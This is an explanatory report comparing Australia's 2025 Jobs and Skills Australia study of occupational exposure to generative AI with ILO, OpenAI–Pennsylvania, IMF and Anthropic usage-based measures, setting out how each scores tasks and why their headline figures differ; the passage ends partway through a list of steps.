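# Australia's generative AI workforce study compared with international research on AI exposure

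## What did the Australian study measure, and what did it find?

Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) examines how far generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request, could take over or assist the work in almost every Australian occupation. Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) is the national government agency that analyses the country's labour market and training system and publishes employment projections. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities have done similar work, giving each occupation a score for its "exposure" to AI. Scores from different studies are not interchangeable, because the meaning of a score depends on what the researchers counted.

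JSA released the study in three parts. The Overarching Report came out on 14 August 2025, with the main findings and ten recommendations on skills and the labour market. Five analysis papers and eight case studies followed on 2 September. On 30 September JSA added two more case studies, technical notes explaining how it produced the scores, and a sixth analysis paper, which covers how exposure differs between groups of workers.

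### Exposure, automation and augmentation

JSA uses "exposure" to mean the feasible application of current technology to existing work tasks, not a forecast of job loss. Automation means technology carries out a task that a person used to do, while augmentation means the person still does the task with the help of a new tool. JSA distinguishes both from adoption (whether anybody uses the technology) and adaptation (how firms reorganise work once they do, and what new occupations appear). An occupation can therefore have a high exposure score and stay unchanged for years, because nobody has bought the software or because customers want a human being. JSA's examples are delivering legal judgments and sensitive news, which software could in principle do but people are unlikely to allow.

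Researchers score tasks rather than whole jobs because a job consists of many tasks, and technology rarely affects all of them at once. Large numbers of weavers kept working after power looms arrived, for example, but they spent more of their time fixing machines and minding several looms at once, a change that a single score for the whole job would have missed.

### How JSA produced the scores

JSA based its scores on the Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations (ANZSCO), which lists the main tasks of each occupation. It used version 1.3, from 2013, at the level of four-digit codes (1341, for instance, is child care centre managers). Newer classifications exist, including one from November 2024, but JSA wanted scores it could join to other Australian data on jobs and skills, most of which still use the 2013 codes.

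JSA then gave each task to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, with two different prompts. In the augmentation prompt, JSA asked for a score from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could change the way people do the task so that productivity or quality rises "without reducing the amount of labour required". In the automation prompt, it asked only for "a score of potential automation with GPT Technology", also from 0 to 1, with a brief justification, given that the job is in Australia. It did not define automation or say whether a task still counts as automated if a person has to check the result. JSA also did not explain in either prompt how a 0.3 differs from a 0.7.

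The condition about labour is odd because it excludes cases that fit JSA's general definition of augmentation. If a nurse uses an AI tool to write up her notes in half the time, this is augmentation under the general definition, since she still does the task and the tool helps. Under the wording given to GPT-4, it is augmentation only if she puts in as much labour as before, perhaps by writing better notes. Much of what people ordinarily mean by "AI helps me with this" would fail that test if GPT-4 applied it strictly, and it is hard to tell from the number alone whether it did.

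Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different score each time. JSA reduced this variation, but did not eliminate it, by setting the "temperature", the parameter that controls the randomness, to 0.3 and by using a feature of OpenAI's software that forces the answer into a numeric field between 0 and 1.

JSA calculated each occupation's automation score as the unweighted average of its tasks' automation scores, and calculated the augmentation score the same way. It also reported the standard deviation across tasks, so readers can tell an occupation whose tasks are all moderately automatable from one that mixes highly automatable tasks with tasks only a person can do.

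JSA's worked example is the child care centre manager:

| Task | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Directing and supervising child carers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keeping the centre safe | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Providing care before and after school and in holidays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Complying with government requirements | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Developing programs for the children | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Liaising with parents | 0.3 | 0.7 |
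| Recruiting and developing staff | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Maintaining records and accounts | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.31** | **0.65** |

JSA interprets the safety scores to mean that a person would have to do most of the work in most situations (0.2) but could benefit from AI tools, for example in assessing risks or analysing safety data (0.6).

The two scores for each task measure separate things, and both can be high. For record-keeping they add up to 1.5, so they cannot be shares of one task. For the same reason, the manager's average automation score of 0.31 does not mean that software could do 31% of the job. JSA says the scores are for comparing tasks and occupations, and that they estimate neither the percentage of tasks AI could automate nor the time it could save. Without record-keeping, the average automation score would fall to 0.26, and that task also accounts for most of the spread.

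### How many Australians work in exposed occupations

To get from occupations to people, JSA weighted the scores by the number of workers in each occupation at the 2021 census. It called a score of 0.7 or more high, 0.5 to 0.7 medium, 0.25 to 0.5 low, and anything under 0.25 very low. With the bottom two bands merged, the workforce divides as follows:

| | Low or very low augmentation | Medium augmentation | High augmentation | All workers |
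|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Medium automation | 0% | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| Low or very low automation | 13% | 49% | 17% | 79% |
| All workers | 13% | 56% | 31% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of workers. The 4% are people in occupations whose tasks average 0.7 or more for automation. This does not mean that AI could do 4% of Australia's work, or that the other 96% of workers have no automatable tasks. The child care centre manager, for example, is among the 49% in the table's largest cell, even though her accounts are highly automatable.

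The occupations with high automation scores are mostly in clerical and sales work. On a scale of 0 to 100, keyboard operators and telemarketers score 81, filing and registry clerks 76, and tourism and travel advisers 73. Augmentation scores are highest in more skilled occupations. Women have higher average scores than men on both measures, largely because of the jobs they hold. For example, 3.7% of working women are general clerks, an occupation with a high automation score. In a separate grouping by JSA, 62% of women were in occupations with higher augmentation potential, compared with 46% of men. The share was 27% among workers aged 15 to 24, many of whom are sales assistants, kitchenhands and waiters.

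JSA's main conclusion is that generative AI has far more potential to augment occupations than to automate them. The ranking within each column seems fairly reliable, since few people would be surprised to find clerks above cleaners. The comparison between the columns is less reliable. It requires treating 0.65 on one scale as more than 0.31 on another, but GPT-4 produced the two numbers in response to differently worded questions, only one of which came with a definition. A stricter definition of augmentation, or a looser one of automation, might have narrowed the gap considerably.

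The results also depend on the cut-offs. James Lennox and Janine Dixon, economists at Victoria University in Melbourne, calculated in *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (2026) that the median worker's occupation scores 0.661 for augmentation and 0.357 for automation. The augmentation median is just below the 0.7 cut-off for "high". Lennox and Dixon used slightly broader occupational groups than JSA did for its table, but if half the workforce is above 0.661 and 31% is above 0.7, about a fifth of all workers are between the two. A small upward shift in GPT-4's scoring would have moved them from medium to high.

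The table also has two zeros under low augmentation, which means that practically nobody works in an occupation that is automatable but not augmentable. Lennox and Dixon, citing a communication from JSA, report a substantial overlap among tasks too, with those that score high for automation tending to score high for augmentation. The technology may in fact affect tasks this way, but both prompts may also partly measure how much of a task consists of handling text.

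### Why JSA dropped the older index, and how it checked the new one

JSA had begun with a different measure. Earlier Australian reports had used AIOE (AI Occupational Exposure), an index by the US researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans that links AI applications to human abilities instead of tasks. JSA dropped it for three main reasons. Its single score doesn't distinguish between AI replacing workers and helping them. It gives higher scores to language-heavy occupations, so judges and barristers rank above legal and court clerks. Its list of AI applications also goes back to 2010. JSA switched to a method the ILO published in 2023, in which GPT-4 scores tasks for automation, and added the direct score for augmentation.

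JSA also argued that scoring tasks avoids assumptions about how well AI performs. This is hard to accept, because the method uses GPT-4 to estimate what AI can do with each task. In the same notes, JSA lists the assumptions it adopted from the ILO, including that GPT-4's predictions probably lean towards technological optimism.

JSA's main quantitative test of its automation scores compared them with opinions collected by the website Will Robots Take My Job on whether robots could replace a given occupation. The correlation was 0.25, compared with -0.125 for AIOE. JSA took this as support for its change of method, and the result does favour its scores over AIOE. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, because it means that one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). The nine occupations that JSA printed as illustrations show much closer agreement, with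 a correlation that works out at about 0.78. Keyboard operators, for example, have 91 for opinion and 81 for the automation score, and judicial and legal professionals have 28 and 34. However, most of the nine came top on one measure or another, which is where one would expect to find clear cases.

Even a high correlation would not have shown that the scores predict job loss, because the test compared them with opinions about job loss rather than actual losses. GPT-4 also learned from text on the web, so any agreement with web opinion may partly reflect a shared source. The negative figure for AIOE is weaker evidence against that measure than it looks, since AIOE was never meant to predict which workers AI would replace. Nor did the test check the augmentation score, on which the headline finding rests. JSA did show its results to its steering group, a ministerial advisory board and the ILO,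 whose staff noted that the approach was in line with their own, but this was a check on the method more than on the accuracy of the results.

A better test would compare the scores with how workers use AI or what happens to their jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides data on use in the United States, from a nationally representative survey that links generative AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. Exposure scores explained only some of the survey's findings. For Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations compared JSA's scores with employment data in July 2026. Lennox and Dixon, who rely on the scores in their own work, wrote that nobody had systematically validated the method against observed adoption. In slides for a June 2026 conference, they called such scores "intrinsically hard to validate".

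JSA listed several caveats. The scores are based on the assumption that everyone adopts generative AI to its full potential, so actual automation and augmentation will be lower. They exclude tasks and occupations that do not exist yet. The task lists are from 2013, and many jobs have changed since. JSA also expected the scores to change as AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, become more common. It thought agents would apply most directly to structured, routine tasks, many of which already score high for automation.

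JSA weighted all tasks equally in its scores. To test this, it matched the ANZSCO tasks to another Australian dataset, which records how much time workers spend on each task, and recalculated the scores. They did not change much. JSA regarded the exercise as experimental and kept the unweighted averages because the time figures might seem more accurate than they were.

The child care example shows why the result is unsurprising. Seven of the manager's eight tasks have automation scores of 0.2 or 0.3, so redistributing weight among them barely changes her overall score. Even if record-keeping took up 40% of her week, with the other tasks sharing the rest equally, her score would rise only to about 0.43, which is still "low". The check cannot account for how important each task is to the job. JSA's footnote on surgeons gives an example: if AI assisted only with the surgery itself, the average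 over all of a surgeon's tasks could be low even though the task that defines the job had changed.

### From scores to economic scenarios

JSA also fed the scores into a model of the whole Australian economy, built with Victoria University's Centre of Policy Studies, and ran three scenarios to 2050. In the first, automation and augmentation spread together and reach half their potential after 8 years. In the second, health, education and public administration lag, reaching half after 12 years. In the third, augmentation reaches half its potential in 5 years and automation in 10. The model converts the scores into shares of tasks, on average 13% automated and 55% augmented, and treats all the time saved as labour released for other work. JSA found that employment growth first falls below its ordinary projection and later overtakes it. General clerks, receptionists and bookkeepers are among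 the largest losers by 2050, and cleaners, nurses and hospitality workers are among the gainers. However, JSA assumed the dates of adoption, and also assumed that AI costs firms almost nothing, with automation needing almost no capital and augmentation no investment. In practice firms pay for computing, data and training, and some would find that a tool costs more than it saves. Leaving out these costs exaggerates the gains and removes one of the main reasons for firms to hold back. JSA therefore presented the scenarios as illustrations of how the order of adoption matters, not as forecasts.

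This model uses the scores to determine percentages of tasks, although JSA had warned against reading them that way. It also assumes that augmentation releases labour, although JSA had asked GPT-4 about augmentation that does not reduce labour. These choices are not unreasonable as a starting point, but they give the scores a meaning that the original question did not have, and the results depend on it.

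In April 2026, Lennox and Dixon used the same scores in a model of the whole economy. In their model, each task can be done by a worker alone, by a worker with AI services, or by equipment with AI services, and firms choose the cheapest option. AI now has a price, which covers computing services, machinery and electricity. Lennox and Dixon compared an economy that has fully absorbed generative AI with one that has none, and found GDP 29.8% higher. Household consumption, their measure of welfare, rose by only 16.2%, because the economy must invest much more to maintain its larger stock of equipment. Firms augmented 46.7% of tasks and automated 9.1%, somewhat less than in JSA's scenarios. Labour's share of national income fell from 60.0% to 52.4%. Employment fell by up to 22% in some lower-skilled office occupations and grew by up to 13% in some manual ones, though most of the change was in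 what people do within their occupations. The model holds total employment fixed, so it cannot be used to determine whether AI causes unemployment.

It is worth seeing how little of the 29.8% the scores themselves determine. Lennox and Dixon treat an augmentation score *e* as the share of an occupation's tasks in which AI would raise a worker's productivity at all, if AI were free and automation impossible. How large the improvement is, task by task, comes from an assumed probability distribution (a Fréchet distribution), whose scale κ they set so that

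1 − *e* = exp(−κ^α).

The parameter α determines how many tasks see exceptionally large productivity gains, and the augmentation scores don't measure it. In an occupation with the average score, 0.638, AI would at least double productivity in about 3% of tasks if α is 5, the value in the main simulation. That share would be about 12% if α is 3 and under 1% if α is 7. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, the longer version of their work, Lennox and Dixon (2026) varied this and other assumptions and obtained GDP gains from 18.3% to 45.9%.

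## How do the ILO, OpenAI–Pennsylvania and IMF estimates differ from it?

JSA took the automation half of its method from the ILO, so the ILO's results are the closest to JSA's. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania also had GPT-4 rate tasks, but they asked how much time AI would save. The IMF's figures are the furthest from JSA's because the IMF kept and corrected AIOE, the index that JSA dropped.

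### The ILO's 2023 rule for augmentation

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, which the ILO published in August 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond made the first global estimates of employment exposed to generative AI. They started from the 436 occupations and 3,123 tasks listed in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. They also had GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for each occupation, partly so that every average would cover the same number of tasks (the official lists run from 4 to 14). GPT-4 then scored the tasks from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate them. An obvious weakness of having one model both write and score the tasks is that it may describe a job mainly through the parts that people write about, which are often the parts a language model handles well.

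Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond inferred augmentation potential from the pattern of GPT-4's automation scores within each occupation, rather than asking GPT-4 about it directly. They classed an occupation as having automation potential if its scores were high and close together. An occupation had augmentation potential if its average score was low but its scores varied widely, on the reasoning that software could take over some tasks while the rest still needed a person. They called the occupations in between "the big unknown".

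Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, an update with the same main title, set numerical bands on the same two statistics. Write μ for the average of an occupation's task scores and σ for their standard deviation. The band that aligns closely with the old augmentation category requires

μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5,

and the band that corresponds to the old automation category requires

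μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5.

For example, the tasks of child care centre managers in JSA's study have an average automation score of 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Their μ + σ is therefore roughly 0.47, just too low for the occupation to count as an augmentation job, and the 2025 bands would give it "minimal exposure". But when JSA asked GPT-4 directly about augmentation, the same tasks averaged 0.65.

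If GPT-4 had given the managers' record-keeping an automation score of 0.8 instead of 0.7, the average would have risen to 0.325 and the standard deviation to about 0.19. These add up to 0.51, so the job would have qualified as an augmentation job, though only one task had become easier to automate and nothing about supervising carers or talking to parents had changed. By contrast, a job in which AI could help a little with every task but take over none would never qualify, even though most people would call it a clear case of augmentation, because its automation scores would all be low and close together.

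The ILO's 2023 study put 2.3% of global employment in the automation category, 13% in augmentation and 16.2% in the "big unknown". The shares for automation and augmentation were 5.5% and 13.4% in high-income countries, and 0.4% and 10.4% in low-income countries. JSA found that 87% of Australian workers were in occupations with medium or high augmentation scores. This is far above the ILO's 13.4% mainly because JSA counted occupations whose tasks AI could improve, while the ILO counted occupations with an uneven mix of automatable and non-automatable tasks.

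### The ILO's 2025 update

For the update, the ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, and added human ratings to the scoring. Gmyrek and colleagues used Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08. They drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks and surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each respondent was asked to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group on a slider from 0 (no potential for automation by generative AI) to 100 (full potential). After dropping respondents who mostly answered "don't know", they had 52,558 usable ratings.

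These ratings have limited value as expert judgement because a group such as "professionals" is very broad and, for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. Craft workers gave welding an average rating of 0.43, which seems too high for software that produces text and images.

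Experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues chose experts who knew labour markets rather than AI, because technology specialists tend to overstate what technology can do in a workplace. The experts cut the score for welding to 0.05 and raised some others, such as the score for estimating a household budget, which went from 0.37 to 0.64. Each expert saw the survey average before deciding whether to change it, which probably kept some scores closer to that average than a blind review would have.

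The team then used two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, to reconcile the survey and expert scores. For each task, each model received both scores and proposed a final one with reasons. The two models' proposed scores had a correlation of 0.96. This is a sign of consistency, as Gmyrek and colleagues concluded, but both models received the same two human scores, which alone would have made their answers more similar. The models next adjusted the scores of the 2,253 tasks that the experts had not seen, using similar reviewed tasks as a guide. Finally, GPT-4o scored the ISCO-08 tasks with examples from the adjusted set in its prompt, and the team checked by hand 364 tasks whose scores had moved by more than a quarter since 2023.

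A language model still produces the ILO's scores, as it does JSA's, but it now has human-reviewed examples to imitate. The ILO also told its models that a score of 1, the top of the scale, means generative AI can do the task without a human operator. JSA's automation prompt did not define the top of its scale.

The update replaced the three old categories with four "gradients" of exposure and two bands below them:

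| Band | Rule for an occupation's task scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest) | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4, if in no gradient |
| Not exposed | Everything else |

(Read literally, the rule has a hole. An occupation that averages 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.15 is too uneven for gradient 4 and too high for gradient 3.)

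About 25% of workers worldwide are in one of the four exposure gradients, and 3.3% are in gradient 4, the highest. The share in any of the four is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Women are more exposed than men, especially in gradient 4, which in high-income countries includes 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men. Gmyrek and colleagues describe these shares as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect if firms implemented it fully.

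Clerical occupations have lower average scores than in 2023. GPT-4 had given tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments scores of up to 0.9, which two years of use showed to be too optimistic. Most of the 13 occupations in gradient 4 are still clerical, including data entry clerks, typists, bookkeeping clerks and general office clerks. Web and media developers, database specialists, statisticians and several financial and software occupations moved up because the models could now handle images, audio and video and had begun to carry out multi-step work.

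The average score over all occupations hardly changed (0.30 in 2023, 0.29 in 2025), but the scores within each occupation are now much closer together. An occupation with a low average gets into gradient 1 only if its scores vary enough, so a narrower spread can move it out of the gradient even if AI is no less useful in that occupation. This probably partly explains why gradients 1 to 3 hold 20.5% of global employment, while augmentation and the big unknown together held 29.2% in 2023.

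*Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), a later ILO working paper, again uses the older distinction between automation and augmentation. It finds that developing economies are less exposed to automation than advanced ones but have comparable potential for augmentation.

### "GPTs are GPTs" and the halved-time test

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, measured something simpler than either the ILO or JSA. (The title is a pun: generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies.) They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Each task received one of three labels:

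- **E0:** no exposure, because the saving is too small or the quality falls.
- **E1:** direct exposure, where the language model alone is enough to halve the time.
- **E2:** exposure only if somebody builds additional software on top of the model, with image systems counted here too.

Eloundou and colleagues admit that the halved-time threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could understand it easily, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. Still, a rater can more easily picture what would make a halved-time judgment wrong than what would make an augmentation score of 0.6 wrong.

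Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the test, with GPT-4 using a slightly reworded rubric. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew what language models could do but mostly had no experience of the jobs, the opposite of the ILO's choice of raters.

Let E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label. Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three measures:

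α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound because it counts only what the model can do alone. Zeta is an upper bound because it assumes that all the extra software exists. Beta, which Anthropic later used in its own measure, gives half weight to tasks that need the software, as a rough allowance for the investment required. That weight is a convention and isn't based on data about how often such software appears. Across occupations, the human ratings averaged 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta.

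Under β, the measure behind the result most newspapers repeated, around 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. These percentages are based on a weighted count of tasks, so an occupation in which every task needed extra software would have a β of exactly 0.5. The results also depend heavily on the measure used. Based on the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was 3% under α and 49% under ζ. Both figures use the same labels and differ only in how much software people are assumed to build.

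Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks for α. Because both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had assigned those labels at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for α, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ, so they agreed much better on whether AI could ever help with a task than on whether a language model was enough by itself.

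Higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. O*NET groups jobs by how much preparation they need. In the group needing the least, no workers had a β above 0.5, compared with 34.5% in the second-highest group and 26.5% in the highest. In this respect, β resembles JSA's augmentation scores more than its automation scores.

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Their test could not have separated augmentation from automation anyway. If a task takes half as long, one person can do twice as much of it, or an employer can have the same amount done by half as many people. Which happens depends on demand, regulation and what the employer wants, and a task description includes none of these. Writing up a nurse's notes in half the time is a doubtful case of augmentation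 under JSA's wording, but it clearly meets the halved-time test, whether or not the hospital then cuts nursing hours.

### The IMF: exposure plus the setting of the job

The IMF's estimates use AIOE, which scores human abilities rather than tasks. AIOE starts from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and the 52 abilities listed in O*NET, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. Online survey respondents judged whether each application relates to each ability, and adding up their answers gives each ability an exposure value. An occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by how important each ability is to the job and how much of it the job requires. A high score means that the job relies on abilities close to what AI does, but it doesn't show whether AI could do any particular part of the job.

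Like JSA, IMF economists wanted to separate the workers AI would help from those it would replace. Their remedy was to add a second index. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, constructed a measure of complementarity, θ, from two parts of O*NET. One part describes the context of the work, including face-to-face communication, responsibility for other people's health, physical proximity, the consequences of an error and how structured the work is. The other is the "job zone", the amount of education and training that the job needs. They reasoned that society is less likely to hand a job over to AI without supervision where mistakes are grave, as in flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease, and that workers with long training can more easily learn to use AI as a tool. They then reduced each occupation's exposure according to its complementarity:

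adjusted exposure = AIOE × [1 − (θ − θ_min)],

where θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. The occupation with the lowest θ keeps its full exposure, and one whose θ is 0.3 higher loses 30% of it. After this adjustment clerical workers have the highest exposure, while professionals and managers drop down the ranking.

JSA deliberately left much of what goes into θ out of its scores. It treats people's unwillingness to let software deliver a legal judgment as a matter of adoption, separate from exposure, whereas in the IMF's approach that unwillingness makes the job complementary. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the work contexts by their own judgement and warn that the measure could become less applicable as people come to trust AI with more serious decisions. They also note that high complementarity does not protect a worker who lacks the skills to use AI.

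In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) applied the two indices to employment around the world. For their main figures, they classified occupations on each index separately instead of using the adjusted score. A job is "high exposure" if its AIOE is above that of the median occupation, and "high complementarity" if its θ is. About 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies were high exposure. Of all jobs in advanced economies, 27% combined high exposure with high complementarity, where AI was more likely to support the worker, and 33% combined it with low complementarity, where the risk of replacement was greater.

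A median cut-off makes exposure relative, because it classes about half of all occupations as highly exposed however capable AI is. The 60% figure therefore means that 60% of workers in advanced economies are in the more exposed half of occupations. It would stay the same if every AI system became twice as capable but the ranking of occupations did not change.

The global figure is also limited because AIOE describes American jobs. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, adapted the index to the tasks that workers do in 108 countries. They found that exposure was about 0.8 US standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different work. The IMF's 40% is therefore probably too high for poorer countries, but this should matter less for Australia.

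The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) used online vacancies to find regions where employers ask for more AI-related skills. Five years after the skills appeared, employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, the IMF's riskiest category, was 3.6% lower in those regions than elsewhere. Greater demand for AI skills was not linked to any gain in overall employment in US local labour markets.

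This is better evidence than a comparison with opinions because it concerns actual employment in the group that the index identifies. But a vacancy that lists AI skills is only an indirect sign that a firm uses AI, and regions with many such vacancies differ from others in ways that could also affect clerical jobs. Any skill with five years of follow-up by January 2026 must also have appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 3.6% therefore mostly reflects earlier kinds of AI and is not an estimate of the effect of the technology JSA scored.

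### Why 4%, 25% and 60% are not rival estimates

| Figure | Workers covered | Which of them count |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (JSA) | Australian workers at the 2021 census | Those in occupations averaging 0.7 or more for automation |
| About 25% (ILO, 2025) | Workers worldwide | Those in any of the four gradients, including occupations with a low average and a few automatable tasks |
| About 60% (IMF, 2024) | Workers in advanced economies | Those in occupations above the median on AIOE, whether AI is likely to support or replace them |

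The three figures are compatible because they measure different things. An Australian lawyer could easily be among the IMF's 60%, because her work relies on language and reasoning, and outside JSA's 4%, because most of her individual tasks still require her. It would therefore be meaningless to average the figures or to call one pessimistic and another optimistic.

JSA and the ILO both average automation scores over tasks, so their estimates can be compared at a similar cutoff, which brings them closer together. If the cutoff for JSA's scores is lowered from 0.7 to 0.5, 21% of Australian workers are above it. The ILO's gradients 3 and 4 also begin at an average of 0.5, and they contain 17.3% of employment in high-income countries. These figures are fairly close for two studies with different task lists and prompts, which suggests that most of the apparent gap between 4% and 25% comes from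 the agencies' choice of cutoffs. The similarity is weaker evidence that either figure is right, because both agencies relied on OpenAI's models to score the tasks, and an error common to those models would affect both results.

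## What does recorded use of Claude add?

JSA, the ILO, the OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers and the IMF all estimated what AI could do in a job. The Anthropic Economic Index instead measures what people have used Claude for. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, samples conversations and matches each one to a task in O*NET. The index therefore omits any task that nobody brings to Claude, even if the task seems well suited to AI.

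### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Anthropic's researchers write questions, Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample, and the researchers see only the totals. For privacy reasons, they do not read the conversations. For the first report, in February 2025, they took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later editions also used seven-day samples until June 2026, when Anthropic began sampling continuously. The choice of week can affect the results. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

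The matching identifies a task but not the person's job. If a teacher asks for help with a spreadsheet macro, the conversation counts towards programming. In November 2025, 15% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, fell under educational instruction, and Anthropic (2026) explained that these mostly involved help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. Students who use Claude for homework therefore add to the count for teachers' tasks.

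Anthropic also sorts conversations into five patterns of interaction. Two count as automation. In "directive" use, someone hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), and in feedback loops, they come back with short corrections ("make it more casual"). The other three count as augmentation. They are learning about something, working through a task with Claude in several rounds, and asking for feedback on one's own work. If a nurse pastes in her jottings and asks for finished notes, this counts as automation, although under JSA's general definition she is still doing the task with the help of a tool. Drafting the notes together with Claude would count as augmentation. Claude does the sorting, and feedback loops can be hard to distinguish from several rounds of joint work.

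On Claude.ai the split has moved back and forth:

| Month of the conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures come from Anthropic's January 2026 report. The first report, in February 2025, gave a slightly different split of 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic thought the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August peak had exaggerated it. This may be right, but three samples in ten months are not much to base a trend on, and Anthropic changed the product during that time by adding file creation and memory between conversations.

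### Why the product matters

In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) found that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The interface lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. If an insurer's system sends Claude thousands of letters to sort, there is usually nobody present to learn from the exchange or revise a draft, so the use is automated almost by definition. A report on Claude.ai alone would miss this kind of use, which probably matters most for clerical jobs. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of interface traffic in November 2025, three percentage points more than in August.

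The June 2026 edition shows the same effect among individual users. It compares chats and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, with Claude Code, which is mainly for programming and can work for hours on its own. Anthropic rates how many decisions the user leaves to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, when the product was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. As people move from chat to agents, figures for chat alone will increasingly overstate how collaborative their use of Claude is.

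The June edition appears to be the latest. In mid-November 2026, the Index's web page still showed 26 June as the date of its last update.

### How Australians use Claude

Anthropic compares countries by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. *How Australia Uses Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Australia accounted for 1.6% of Claude.ai use in February 2026, 4.1 times its share of the working-age population, and ranked seventh in the world per head. It had ranked third in an earlier edition. In July 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia had risen to first, with a share of use more than six times its population share. Part of the rise from 4.1 may reflect a change in Anthropic's sampling rather than growth in use. The measure also covers only Claude, so a country whose workers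 prefer Claude to ChatGPT would rank high even if they used no more AI than workers elsewhere.

In February, 46% of Australian conversations were for work, 47% were personal and 7% were for coursework. Future Campus' *AI Assisted Homework Helps Australia To Global Lead in AI Usage* (2026) reports that homework was the most common single use in the June data, at 9.3%, ahead of business operations at 5.7%. Use for work therefore explains only part of Australia's ranking.

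In February, Australians scored 3.38 on the five-point autonomy scale, towards the low end internationally, so they keep more decisions to themselves than most users do. Consistent with this, 54.5% of Australian use was augmentation in the June figures, compared with 51.4% worldwide. Tarre took the Australian figure from Anthropic's briefing material for journalists, and the main text of the June report does not mention Australia. The gap is small and may be due more to what Australians ask for than to how they work. The share of common uses involving computer and mathematical tasks was 8 percentage points lower in Australia than worldwide, and building apps and websites is among the work people delegate most. The shares for management and office tasks were somewhat higher.

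New South Wales and Victoria were the only states with more Claude use per head than the national average. The Australian Capital Territory was below average, although its workforce includes many public servants who do the kind of office work that exposure studies usually score highly. Anthropic suggests that public servants may face barriers to adopting Claude. They may also be using other AI tools at work, which these data would not show.

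The Australian sample covers too few tasks to score occupations. Anthropic observed 171 distinct O*NET tasks in Australian use, compared with 3,258 worldwide. Usage-based scores for Australian jobs therefore have to come from global data.

### Observed exposure, step by step

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned the global data into such a score. They are economists at Anthropic, and they intended "observed exposure" as a measure of the risk that AI displaces workers. They calculated it in four steps:

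1. They kept the tasks that a language model could feasibly speed up, which are those with a β of 0.5 or 1 in the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
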